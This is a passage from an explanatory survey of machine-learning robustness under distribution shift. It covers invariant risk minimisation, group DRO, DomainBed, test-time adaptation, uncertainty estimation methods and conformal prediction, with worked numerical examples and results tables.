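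Making the features similar can also do harm. Suppose that half the familiar photographs show cows, but 90% of the new ones do. If raising λ has reduced the distance to zero, so that the features have the same distribution in both sets, the classifier must predict "cow" equally often in both. If it predicts "cow" half the time, its error is at least 40% on the new photographs, and if it does so 90% of the time, its error is at least 40% on the familiar ones. At any rate in between, the two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points.

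### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, look for features whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment. Their method, IRM, needs training data from several labelled environments, such as different hospitals or countries, but no data from the new environment.

A simple model shows the idea. Suppose a network predicts the severity Y of an illness from the patient's exposure X₁ to its cause and from the dose of medicine X₂ that a doctor chose after seeing the patient:

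Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²,
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

The best linear prediction from both is

X₁ / (σ² + 1) + X₂ · σ² / (σ² + 1).

If σ² is 10 at one hospital and 20 at another, the weight on the dose is 0.91 at the first and 0.95 at the second. The best prediction from exposure alone is X₁ at both. It is less accurate at these two hospitals than a prediction that also uses the dose, but it still works at a third where doctors prescribe differently.

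IRM therefore searches for features Φ on which one and the same final classifier w is optimal in every environment. Checking this exactly would require a second optimisation inside each training step, so the practical version uses a penalty:

min over Φ of Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

R_e is the error in environment e, λ here is the weight of the penalty, and w is a number that multiplies the network's output. If making w slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in some environment, the slope of the error with respect to w is not zero there, so the output doesn't suit that environment and the penalty rises.

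Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Coloured MNIST, in which a network has to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the rest. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so a network that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy at best. They also coloured each digit red or green, and the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. With ordinary training, the network scored 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test, far worse than guessing. With IRM, it scored 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only grey digits scored 73.0% in the test, so the IRM network had learned to mostly ignore colour.

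Coloured MNIST is an easy case, because it has two environments and only one feature whose relation to the label changes. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others, the unstable features, have one that varies. When the data are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the right solution only if there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, its solution relies on unstable features, and a classifier that uses only unstable features can have a lower training error than the one IRM is meant to find. Photographs probably have far more unstable features than any dataset has environments.

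The result is worse without the linear assumption. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that nearly minimises the IRM objective and behaves almost perfectly on the training environments. In an environment far enough from those, it gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained classifier on nearly every input. If the unstable features' correlation with the label is reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. The objective therefore does not rule out such a classifier, although training might still find a better one. More examples from the same environments would not help, because the analysis already assumes unlimited examples from each.

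### Training for the worst group

Another approach, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), needs someone to label the groups that a shortcut would harm. It minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over groups g of E_(x,y) in g [ L(f_θ(x), y) ].

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this changes little by itself. A large network can memorise its training data, including all 56 photographs of water birds on land among the 4,795 in Waterbirds. The training error is then close to zero in every group, so group DRO has nothing left to improve, even though the network fails on new water birds on land. Group DRO worked much better when the team also stopped training early, before the network could memorise the data:

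| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 97.3% | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, full length | 97.4% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and the shortcut is to treat words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction. Networks trained the ordinary way did much worse on the smallest image groups when training was stopped early, because a network that can't fit all the data fails on the rare cases first. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect to early stopping on the two image datasets but did not help on MultiNLI.

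Arjovsky and colleagues object that minimising the worst group's error amounts to minimising a weighted average of the groups' errors. In the hospital example, a model trained on any such average still relies heavily on the dose, because the dose is informative at both hospitals. Group DRO is better suited to Waterbirds, where the background suggests the wrong answer in two of the four groups. Group DRO needs data in which the shortcut fails, whereas IRM is supposed to need only data in which the shortcut's strength varies.

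Retraining only the last layer is a way to use such examples with less compute. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues call this method deep feature reweighting. It keeps the rest of the trained network fixed and fits a new last layer on a small set in which all groups are equally common. The method assumes that the network has already learned to detect shape but gives it too little weight. In a balanced set, the background does not help predict the label, so fitting the new layer does not favour using it. The new layer cannot use shape if the network never learned to detect it.

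### DomainBed and later replies

By 2020 there were dozens of specialised methods, but their developers had tested them on different datasets with different networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them under equal conditions (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They trained 45,900 networks across nine methods and seven image datasets, holding out each domain in turn for testing. They tried each method with 20 random choices of settings.

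Developers can choose among those settings using held-out data from the training domains, or can cheat by using labelled data from the test domain. The table gives accuracy for both ways of choosing. The CORAL method matches the average and spread of features across domains.

| Method | All seven datasets, honest choice | All seven datasets, test-domain choice | Coloured MNIST, honest choice | Coloured MNIST, test-domain choice |
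|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |

No method, including the meta-learning method MLDG, beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. IRM's advantage on Coloured MNIST disappeared when the developers could not look at the test domain. Even when they could, IRM was nearly two points behind ordinary training on the other six datasets.

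Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not claim to have refuted the earlier results. Their ordinary training was unusually strong, with varied augmentation, careful tuning and a larger network than in most earlier work. Some specialised methods might also improve with further work. They also doubt that some of the tasks are reasonable, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label a few.

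A later objection, which follows from the work of Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, is that relying on shortcuts rarely lowers a model's score on these benchmarks. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison that largely avoids this problem. They trained text classifiers on documents from two sources, with the positive label about four times as common in one source as in the other, and then reversed the pattern for the test. Relying on signs of a document's source was therefore certain to hurt test performance.

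The specialised methods still gained little. Averaged over three datasets, worst-group accuracy was 57% with ordinary training, 57% with group DRO, 59% with IRM and 60% with last-layer retraining. Last-layer retraining helped on hate speech (58% against 51%) but not on predicting deaths from hospital notes (35% against 37%, within the margin of error). Discarding training examples until the label was equally common in both sources, then training as usual, gave the best result, 65%. Repeating examples from the rarer combinations instead gave 64%.

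This makes it less likely that DomainBed's result is due to its choice of datasets. It also suggests that knowing the shortcut helps more than a sophisticated training objective, because balancing the data requires a source label for every document. Tan and colleagues tested only two sources at a time. With hundreds of sources, many of them rare, balancing would leave very little data.

### Traces of the camera

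People can only balance the data for a shortcut they have noticed. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes one that people cannot see. Cameras, lenses and image compression leave faint traces in the pixels that are related to what a photograph shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. A network can use such traces to help guess the subject.

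To test this, the team recompressed ImageNet's training images, applying a different JPEG setting for each category to a chosen share of its images. As that share rose, the trained networks became more sensitive to compression and, at high shares, less accurate on the original test images. They also became better at detecting other traces of processing, such as resizing, although the team had not linked those to the categories.

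The team then trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet with three extra augmentations, which change colours, blur the image or turn it grey. The augmentations made the network much less sensitive to traces left by the camera and image processing. Accuracy rose from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other renditions of ImageNet categories, from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches, and from 44.2% to 45.0% on ImageNet-C.

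These gains may not come from removing the traces. Training on grey images probably helps with sketches because sketches usually lack colour, and ImageNet-C includes blurred images, so training with blur could help there directly. A second experiment isolates the effect of the traces better. Stojnić and colleagues left several trained models unchanged and added one linear layer to each. They trained a small classifier to predict an image's JPEG setting from the layer's output, and trained the layer to prevent that prediction while keeping its output close to the original features. This improved accuracy on the unfamiliar test sets in many cases, most of all for models that had been very sensitive to traces, such as CLIP. It sometimes reduced accuracy for less sensitive models such as DINOv2.

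The traces are also useful for some tasks. Networks more sensitive to them were better at telling real photographs from AI-generated images, so removing the traces may weaken that ability.

### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

A pretrained network such as CLIP may already have features that work in many conditions, and fine-tuning it on a narrower task can damage them. Suppose a pretrained network computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and a new last layer multiplies it by v. The correct output for the new task is 2(x₁ + x₂), but x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning data.

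If v starts at an arbitrary 0.5 and training adjusts everything at once in small steps, it stops at about v = 1.29 and b₁ = 1.55. Their product is 2, so the network is right on familiar inputs. But training on this data doesn't change b₂, so an unfamiliar input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 produces 1.29 instead of 2. Training the last layer first avoids this by setting v to 2. The error is then already zero, so the second stage, which trains the whole network, has nothing to correct. If the pretrained features don't suit the new task, however, the second stage has to change them and can distort them in the same way.

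Developers can also average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − a) · θ_before + a · θ_after, with a between 0 and 1.

A network with one weight w might have an error of (w − 2)² on familiar inputs and (w − 1)² on unfamiliar ones. If pretraining leaves w at 0 and fine-tuning moves it to 2, the error on unfamiliar inputs is 1 both before and after fine-tuning. Averaging the two weights gives w = 1, where that error is zero. The error on familiar inputs is then 1, compared with 4 before fine-tuning and 0 after it. The averaged network takes no more computation to run than either original, since it is a single network. But the error of a real network need not be bowl-shaped between the two sets of weights, so the average can be worse than both. Choosing the proportions in which to mix them well also requires some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

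### Adapting to unlabelled inputs

Test-time adaptation waits until the unfamiliar inputs arrive. The simplest version uses batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales each feature z:

z′ = γ · (z − m) / s + β.

Here m and s are the feature's average and standard deviation, and γ and β are learned weights. A deployed network normally uses the m and s that it stored during training. If fog lowers a feature in every image, the stored average is too high, and recomputing it from a batch of foggy images removes the error.

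Tent, a method from 2021, also adjusts γ and β to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions, −Σ p_c · log p_c. A prediction of 60% cow and 40% camel has an entropy of 0.67, while one of 90% and 10% has 0.33, so Tent pushes the network towards more confident answers. Tent relies on the network's top prediction usually being right.

Self-supervised updates use a task whose answers come free. Yu Sun and colleagues trained a network both to recognise objects and to tell how far an image had been rotated. After deployment, the program rotates each new image itself, so it knows the right answer and can keep training the shared features. Teja S and Fleuret (2021), in *Test time Adaptation through Perturbation Robustness*, instead penalise disagreement between predictions for an image and two altered copies, using the same divergence as AugMix, and add Tent's entropy term. Unlike Tent, they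 update all the weights. Accuracy was:

| Test set | No adaptation | Tent | Consistency and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.5% | 81.4% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 53.2% | 64.5% | 65.7% |
| VisDA-C | 44.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% |

VisDA-C trains networks on computer renderings of 12 kinds of object and tests them on frames from YouTube videos. The gains are far larger than those of any specialised training method in DomainBed, although the tests differ. Some of the improvement probably comes from recomputing the averages, which earlier researchers found to be a good baseline on corrupted images.

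The conditions were favourable, though, because the networks adapted to batches of 64 or 200 images at a time. Teja S and Fleuret found that the benefit of both methods depends on the batch size. A medical device that receives one scan at a time has no batch to average over.

Mixed batches cause a different problem. Suppose a brightness feature averages 0.8 in daytime images and 0.2 at night. Subtracting each group's average would bring both averages to zero, but a batch with equal numbers of both has an average of 0.5, and subtracting that leaves the day images at +0.3 and the night images at −0.3 on average. If a batch contains only cows, subtracting its average can also remove the features that identify a cow.

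Errors can build up when conditions keep changing. Entropy falls whether a prediction becomes more confidently right or more confidently wrong, and a network that gives every input the same label with full confidence has zero entropy. Each update also starts from the weights left by the last one, so errors can carry over. GeneralizeFormer avoids this by starting afresh for every batch, but it also loses anything useful from earlier batches.

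Asgari Taghanaki, Gholami and colleagues (2022), in *Counterbalancing Teacher*, criticise updating the normalisation statistics because it helps only with the distortion the network has adapted to. They blame batch normalisation, which in their analysis encourages networks to rely on features that vary little in the training data. Removing it lowered errors on unfamiliar images but raised them on familiar ones. To keep errors low on both, they train one network without batch normalisation, then train a second network with it to produce similar features.

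The impossibility theorems apply to every update of this kind. On the Messi question, for example, minimising entropy would only raise an outdated model's confidence in Paris Saint-Germain. If a photograph shows a toaster and the classifier was trained only on animals, the update raises its confidence in one of the animals. Adaptation can therefore improve accuracy while removing the low confidence that would have warned a user of a mistake.

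## The view that the network should report its uncertainty

For some unfamiliar inputs, none of a network's possible outputs is correct. A classifier trained on animals has no label for a toaster, and training it on corrupted copies of its images or adapting it after deployment can only replace one wrong label with another. Supporters of this view want the network to report low confidence in such cases and defer to a person or a safer system.

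Suppose an animal classifier receives 900 photographs of animals and 100 of other objects. It labels 95% of the animals correctly, so it makes 145 errors in total, including all 100 objects. If its confidence is low for 90 of the objects, 30 of the mislabelled animals and 60 of the correctly labelled ones, it can defer those 180 photographs to a person and make only 25 errors on the rest. The classifier is no more accurate, and somebody has to look at the deferred photographs, but most of the mistakes no longer reach a user. This depends on confidence being low for the right inputs, and ordinary networks are often confident on unfamiliar ones.

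### Noise and ignorance

The same probability can describe two different situations. One coin has landed heads in about half of 10,000 tosses. Another has the same picture on both sides, but a bettor doesn't know whether it is heads or tails. The right probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins. More tosses won't improve the prediction for the fair coin, because the uncertainty comes from noise in the world (aleatoric uncertainty). The uncertainty about the trick coin comes from missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), so a single toss removes it by showing which picture the coin has.

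*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reports the same pattern in networks that analyse images. Epistemic uncertainty shrank as the training set grew and rose considerably on test images far from the training data, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore the better sign that an input is unfamiliar, and most of the methods below are meant to estimate it.

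### Averaging over many networks

The Bayesian approach is to keep every network that could explain the training data, weighted by how plausible it is. By Bayes' rule,

p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ),

where p(θ), the prior, is the plausibility of the weights θ before training, and p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the training labels. The prediction for a new input is the average over all networks, weighted by p(θ | D).

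If every training photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, a network that uses shape and one that uses ground colour fit the data equally well. If the prior also favours neither, they have equal posterior weight. Both networks predict "cow" for a cow on grass. For a cow at the beach, the shape network predicts "cow" and the colour network predicts "camel", and this disagreement is the epistemic uncertainty.

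Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network. The prior is also a problem. Researchers usually give each weight an independent normal distribution, but Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) point out in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* that this does little to specify how the network will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

Deep ensembles replace the infinite average with a few networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend training about five networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and averaging their probabilities. They also tried training each network on its own random resample of the data, as is common with decision trees, but this made results worse. Each resample contains only about 63% of the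 distinct examples. Ensembling also reduced the error on ImageNet, from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

Test-time dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, and developers normally turn it off after training. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running each input through the network many times, and using the spread of the outputs to measure uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubt that this approximates the Bayesian average when the developer fixes the share of units switched off in advance, since that average has to depend on the training data.

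They compared the two methods by training on handwritten digits and testing on a mixture of digits and letters. Dropout confidently labelled some letters as digits, so its accuracy could be low even when it answered only above a high confidence threshold. The ensemble was much more reliable. Segonne and colleagues attribute dropout's overconfidence to the strong correlation between its thinned-out networks, which share most of their weights.

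An ensemble's total uncertainty is the entropy of its average prediction, and it splits into two parts:

H(average p) = average of H(p) + [H(average p) − average of H(p)].

The first part is the noise that the members report on average. The second is their disagreement, the same mutual information that the Dirichlet meta-model uses. For three networks that choose between cow and camel, some examples are:

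| Each member's probability of "cow" | Total | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.639 | 0.056 | 0.583 |

The second and third rows have the same average, 50%, and the same total uncertainty. In the second row, all the members treat the photograph as ambiguous, perhaps because the animal is too far away. In the third, each member is nearly certain but they disagree, so almost all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The split works only if the members output probabilities. If a coin lands heads 51% of the time and each member outputs only its best guess, they all output "heads" and the result no longer reflects the noise.

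Disagreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that all the members share. All five networks in an ensemble might rely on ground colour, for example, and agree that a cow at the beach is a camel. In the experiment with letters, the ensemble's members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test of whether the spread of an ensemble's predictions is the right size. Among inputs that receive the same set of predictions, the members' average squared distance from the true frequency should equal their variance. If two members give 40% and 60%, their variance is 0.01. A true frequency of 50% gives an average squared distance of 0.01, but a true frequency of 80% gives 0.10, ten times the variance. Hoarau found that methods with similar predictive performance differed substantially on this test. The test needs labels, so a developer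 can't run it on new conditions until someone has labelled examples from them.

### Measuring distance from the training data

An ensemble of five networks takes five times the memory and computation of one. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) tried to get similar results from a single network. Their example is a chatbot for weather queries, whose users may ask about anything.

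They begin with the best prediction for an input outside the training domain, when the developer knows nothing about the right answer. Under squared error, 90% confidence in "cow" costs 0.01 if the animal is a cow and 0.81 if it is a camel. A prediction of 50% costs 0.25 either way, and every other prediction has a worse worst case. With K classes, the best overall strategy in this worst-case sense is

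p(y | x) = Pr(x is familiar) · p_network(y | x) + Pr(x is unfamiliar) · 1/K.

If a ten-class network gives "cow" 95% but the input has a 20% chance of being familiar, the combined probability of "cow" is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 27%.

Using this formula requires some measure of how far the input is from the training data. An ordinary classifier's confidence depends instead on the distance from the boundary between classes, which is why it can approach 100% far from any training example. The method of Liu and colleagues, SNGP, changes the network in two ways. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model that predicts from an input's similarity to each training example:

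k_i = exp(−‖h − h_i‖² / 2).

Here h and h_i are the network's internal representations of the new input and of training example i. The similarity falls from 0.61 at a distance of 1 to 0.01 at a distance of 3. When all the similarities are close to zero, an exact Gaussian process gives every class's score the same average and a large variance, so the class probabilities become nearly equal.

SNGP also has to stop the earlier layers from giving a toaster the same representation as a cow. It applies to networks in which each layer adds a change g(x) to its input x, and it uses spectral normalisation to limit how fast g can vary. If moving the input by one unit changes g by at most 0.9, then two inputs one unit apart end up between 0.1 and 1.9 units apart, so they can't merge. This preserves distances but doesn't guarantee that they are meaningful. For example, a cow at night could still lie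 further from the daytime cows than a toaster in daylight does.

SNGP performed about as well as a deep ensemble on image classification and on a test of chatbot requests. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) reports that SNGP adds to the benefits of ensembles and data augmentation.

Researchers have also put Gaussian processes inside transformers. Attention already combines information according to similarity, so its output can serve as a Gaussian process's average prediction, and the same mathematics gives a variance for each token. The exact calculation takes eight times as long when the text doubles in length. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) approximates the similarities with a fixed number of random waves, so that doubling the text only doubles the time. Calibration improved with little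 change in accuracy, including on CIFAR-10-C. The tests used image and text classifiers, so they don't show whether the method would work in a large language model that writes long answers.

### Training a network to output its uncertainty

An evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities, so a single pass through it gives both kinds of uncertainty. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) extends the idea to numerical predictions, such as the depth of objects in an image, and presents the speed of a single pass as a main advantage.

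The difficulty lies in the training target. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out which values minimise a common family of evidential losses. With the usual flat prior, the best value for class c is

α_c = 1 + η_c / λ,

where η_c is the true probability of the class and λ is the weight of the term that pulls the distribution towards the flat one. If an animal in a certain kind of photograph is a cow 90% of the time and a camel 10%, and λ is 0.01, the best values are 91 and 11. They are the same after a thousand training examples or a billion. Epistemic uncertainty ought to vanish with unlimited data, but here its size depends on a setting that the developer chose. In experiments it stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved. Maohao Shen also led the work on the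 Dirichlet meta-model, which minimises one of these losses, so the criticism applies to that method too.

No cleverer loss seems able to fix this. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for one that would reward a network for honestly reporting how plausible each set of class probabilities is. The two coins show the obstacle. For any reported distribution R, the expected loss is

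Pr(heads) · L(R, heads) + Pr(tails) · L(R, tails),

and Pr(heads) is 50% for both the fair coin and the trick coin. Every possible report therefore has the same expected loss for one coin as for the other. If "certainly a fair coin" is the best report about the fair coin, it is also at least as good as the honest report about the trick coin.

That argument rules out any loss under which the honest report is always strictly the best. Bengs and colleagues also prove that, for two broad classes of loss, the honest report is sometimes worse than another. They note that the two classes do not quite cover every possible loss, and conclude only that there "seems to be" no suitable one. They think learning epistemic uncertainty requires a Bayesian prior.

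Another approach is to collect more than one label per input. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, use the example of a model that gives a 50% chance that an X-rayed bone needs a cast. Either the scans that get this prediction are ambiguous, or half of them clearly need a cast and half clearly do not, and the model can't distinguish them. With one doctor's label per scan, the labels are split evenly in both cases. With two independent labels, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones. Training on such pairs gives estimates of both kinds of uncertainty that are guaranteed to be right on average. However, some outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once and can't provide a second label. The guarantee also covers only the distribution that supplied the labels,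 not unfamiliar inputs.

Evidential networks may still be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. The sum of their α values tends to be larger for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones, and Shen and colleagues show that training for this closely resembles an existing detection method. They recommend training several ordinary networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. This requires more computation during training but keeps the finished system fast. It also improved detection, especially with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the theoretical criticism but still uses evidential learning as a rough guide to uncertainty about what users' clicks reveal.

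### Training on inputs that should look unfamiliar

Developers can also train the network directly to be uncertain on inputs chosen or made for the purpose. Outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, uses a second collection of real images that belong to none of the classes. Its loss is

E_familiar [ L(f(x), y) ] + λ · E_outliers [ L(f(x), equal probabilities for all classes) ].

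An animal classifier might be trained to have low confidence on outliers such as photographs of furniture and vehicles, in the hope that it will also have low confidence on a toaster. In *Bridging In- and Out-of-distribution Samples for Their Better Discriminability*, Techapanurak, Dang and Okatani (2021) object that success depends on how closely the chosen outliers resemble those the classifier will meet in use, and nobody can measure that resemblance beforehand.

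Noise-contrastive priors create outliers from the training data. For a network that predicts a number, Hafner and colleagues add random noise to a training input and train the network to give a wide distribution for the noisy version, still centred on the original answer. If a flight arrived 20 minutes late, the target for a noisy version of its details might be 20 minutes with a standard deviation of an hour. The noisy inputs lie just outside the training data, and the method relies on high uncertainty there spreading to inputs further away. The uncertainty did spread in a small example with training data in only two narrow bands.

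Segonne and colleagues found that noise-contrastive priors can make the main prediction worse, because the same training step adjusts both the prediction and its uncertainty. They instead train the prediction first and the uncertainty afterwards. They make their artificial inputs by moving real ones step by step towards regions where training data are rare.

Image corruptions can serve the same purpose, but this conflicts with the advice to train on corrupted copies with their original labels. AugMix and similar methods train a network to recognise a cow in fog as confidently as a cow in sunshine. If the fog is so thick that nobody could see the animal, high confidence is a mistake. Techapanurak and colleagues compared ways of using the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, at all five severities, on CIFAR-100. They measured detection with a threshold that let 95% of familiar images pass:

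| Use of corrupted copies in training | Accuracy on clean images | Unfamiliar images detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 23.4% |
| With their original labels | 72.5% | 45.0% |
| As outliers, with equal probabilities for all classes | 76.6% | 85.1% |

Treating the copies as outliers greatly improved detection, but both uses of the copies lowered accuracy on clean images. This is probably because the severe corruptions destroyed the object while the mild ones left it recognisable, so neither kind of label suited every copy.

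Techapanurak and colleagues therefore gave the copies softer labels. They trained a network on clean images and measured its accuracy on each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. In each copy's label, they set the probability of the correct class to the accuracy for that copy's combination and divided the rest equally among the other classes. With ten classes and an accuracy of 55%, the label for a foggy image of a cow would be 55% cow and 5% for each other class. They then trained a new network on clean images and the softly labelled copies, and used the entropy of its predictions as the detection score.

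With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, this network detected 95.6% of images from a resized version of TinyImageNet, compared with 30.8% for outlier exposure and 19.7% for ordinary training. Resizing may explain part of this advantage, since it leaves traces in the pixels and the network had trained on many kinds of image damage.

The soft labels are also flawed as targets because they reflect how well a network does without training on fog, and one trained on fog could do much better. AugMix more than halved one network's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, which means that much of the original uncertainty could be removed. A developer who expects fog and wants correct answers should keep the original label wherever the animal is still visible. Softer labels make more sense when the corruption hides the animal. However, all images with the same corruption and severity get equally soft labels,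 even if the fog hides one cow completely and barely touches another.

Hebbalaguppe, Ghosal and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions*, train a network to put corrupted composite images in an extra "reject" class. They make each composite by pasting a patch from an image of one class into an image of another, such as part of a dog into a photograph of a cat, and then corrupt the result. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, this reduced the area that the network wrongly treated as familiar from 5.65 to 0.37. Corruption alone reduced it to 0.40, while pasting alone increased it to 8.20.

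### Trying every label

Conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML) estimates uncertainty by checking how easily the model could accept each possible answer. Zhou (2020), in *Training on test inputs with amortized conditional normalized maximum likelihood*, illustrates it with a classifier that has trained on sedans and large buses and then receives a limousine. A classifier that relies on length would confidently predict "bus", while one that relies on height would confidently predict "sedan". CNML considers both:

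1. Add the limousine to the training data with the label "sedan", retrain, and record the probability that the new model gives to "sedan".
2. Do the same with the label "bus".
3. Divide each of these probabilities by their sum.

If the retrained models give 95% to "sedan" and 95% to "bus", CNML predicts 50% for each. For an ordinary sedan, the model retrained with the label "sedan" might give that label 99%, while the model retrained with "bus" might give "bus" only 10%, because the other sedans in the data contradict that label. CNML then predicts 0.99 / 1.09, or 91%, for "sedan".

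A very flexible network can fit almost any label to any single input, which would make the prediction close to 50% everywhere. Zhou limits this by penalising implausible weights. Retraining for every label of every input is far too slow, so the amortised version, ACNML, summarises the training data once as an approximate Bayesian distribution over the weights. Each label then needs only a few small updates, though a thousand classes would still require a thousand sets of updates per image. ACNML was underconfident on clean CIFAR-10 images, but on heavily corrupted ones it was much better calibrated than the other methods, which were severely overconfident.

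### Sets of answers

Conformal prediction works with any finished classifier and returns a set of labels instead of one. The basic version has three steps:

1. For each of n held-out examples, compute the score 1 − p, where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up, as the cut-off q. Here a is the error rate that the developer will accept.
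3. For a new input, return every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 examples and an acceptable error rate of 10%, q is the 90th score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 20%. A photograph with 55% for cow, 30% for camel and 15% for horse gets the set {cow, camel}.

If the new input comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, however bad the classifier is. This is because the new input's score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. A poor classifier satisfies the guarantee by returning larger sets.

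The argument fails under a distribution shift, because the new scores may be higher than the old ones. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability below 20% on four out of ten night photographs, its sets contain the correct label for only 60% of them. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proved that weighting restores the guarantee under covariate shift. Each held-out example gets the weight Q(x) / P(x), which is how many times more common that kind of input is in use than in the held-out data. If night photographs are 10% of the held-out examples but 50% of the new inputs, each one gets a weight of five.

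The developer has to know or estimate these weights, and weighting cannot help if the held-out data contain no night photographs at all. It also fails if the correct answers have changed, which the developer cannot detect from unlabelled inputs. If the photograph shows a toaster, even a set of every animal on the list would not contain the right label.

### When maximum uncertainty is wrong

Outlier exposure and the worst-case argument for SNGP both treat equal probabilities for all classes as the ideal output on an unfamiliar input. This can discard useful knowledge. The letter B looks like an 8, or perhaps a 1 and a 3 squeezed together, but not like a 2. A digit classifier that assigned equal probabilities to all ten digits when shown a B would make 2 as likely as 8.

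Assigning equal probabilities to all ten digits gives a loss of ln 10 = 2.30 whatever the right digit is. Giving 8 a probability of 80% and dividing the rest equally among the other nine digits gives a loss of 0.22 if the answer is 8 and 3.81 if it is not. The second prediction is better on average if such shapes turn out to be 8 more than about 42% of the time. The worst-case argument favours equal probabilities because it assumes that the developer knows nothing about the right answer, but here the shape provides some evidence.

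Which output is better depends on how the network is used. If it reads handwritten phone numbers, a shape like B is probably a careless 8, but if it may also receive letters, a confident 8 could be a serious mistake. Researchers who train on digits and measure uncertainty on letters assume the second use, so they give equal probabilities a good score and count the ensemble's agreement on the letter I as a failure.

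A network could serve both uses with two separate outputs: the probability that the image shows a digit, and the probability of each digit if it does. For the letter B, the first output would be low, and in the second, 8 would still be the most probable digit. Liu and colleagues' formula combines the two outputs into a single set of probabilities, so a user can no longer tell an unfamiliar shape from a badly written digit.

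## Whether gains reach changes that were absent from training

Many of the methods above raised accuracy on inputs that researchers had classed as unfamiliar. Supporters see these gains as generalisation. They argue that a network that copes with fog, blur and sketches has learned to use features such as shape, which should also help with changes nobody has foreseen. Critics reply that these inputs are no longer unfamiliar, because the training data now contain something much like them. The disagreement matters to a hospital about to buy a new type of scanner, because only the supporters' account gives it reason to expect the network to cope with a change that no developer simulated.

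### Early experiments with distorted images

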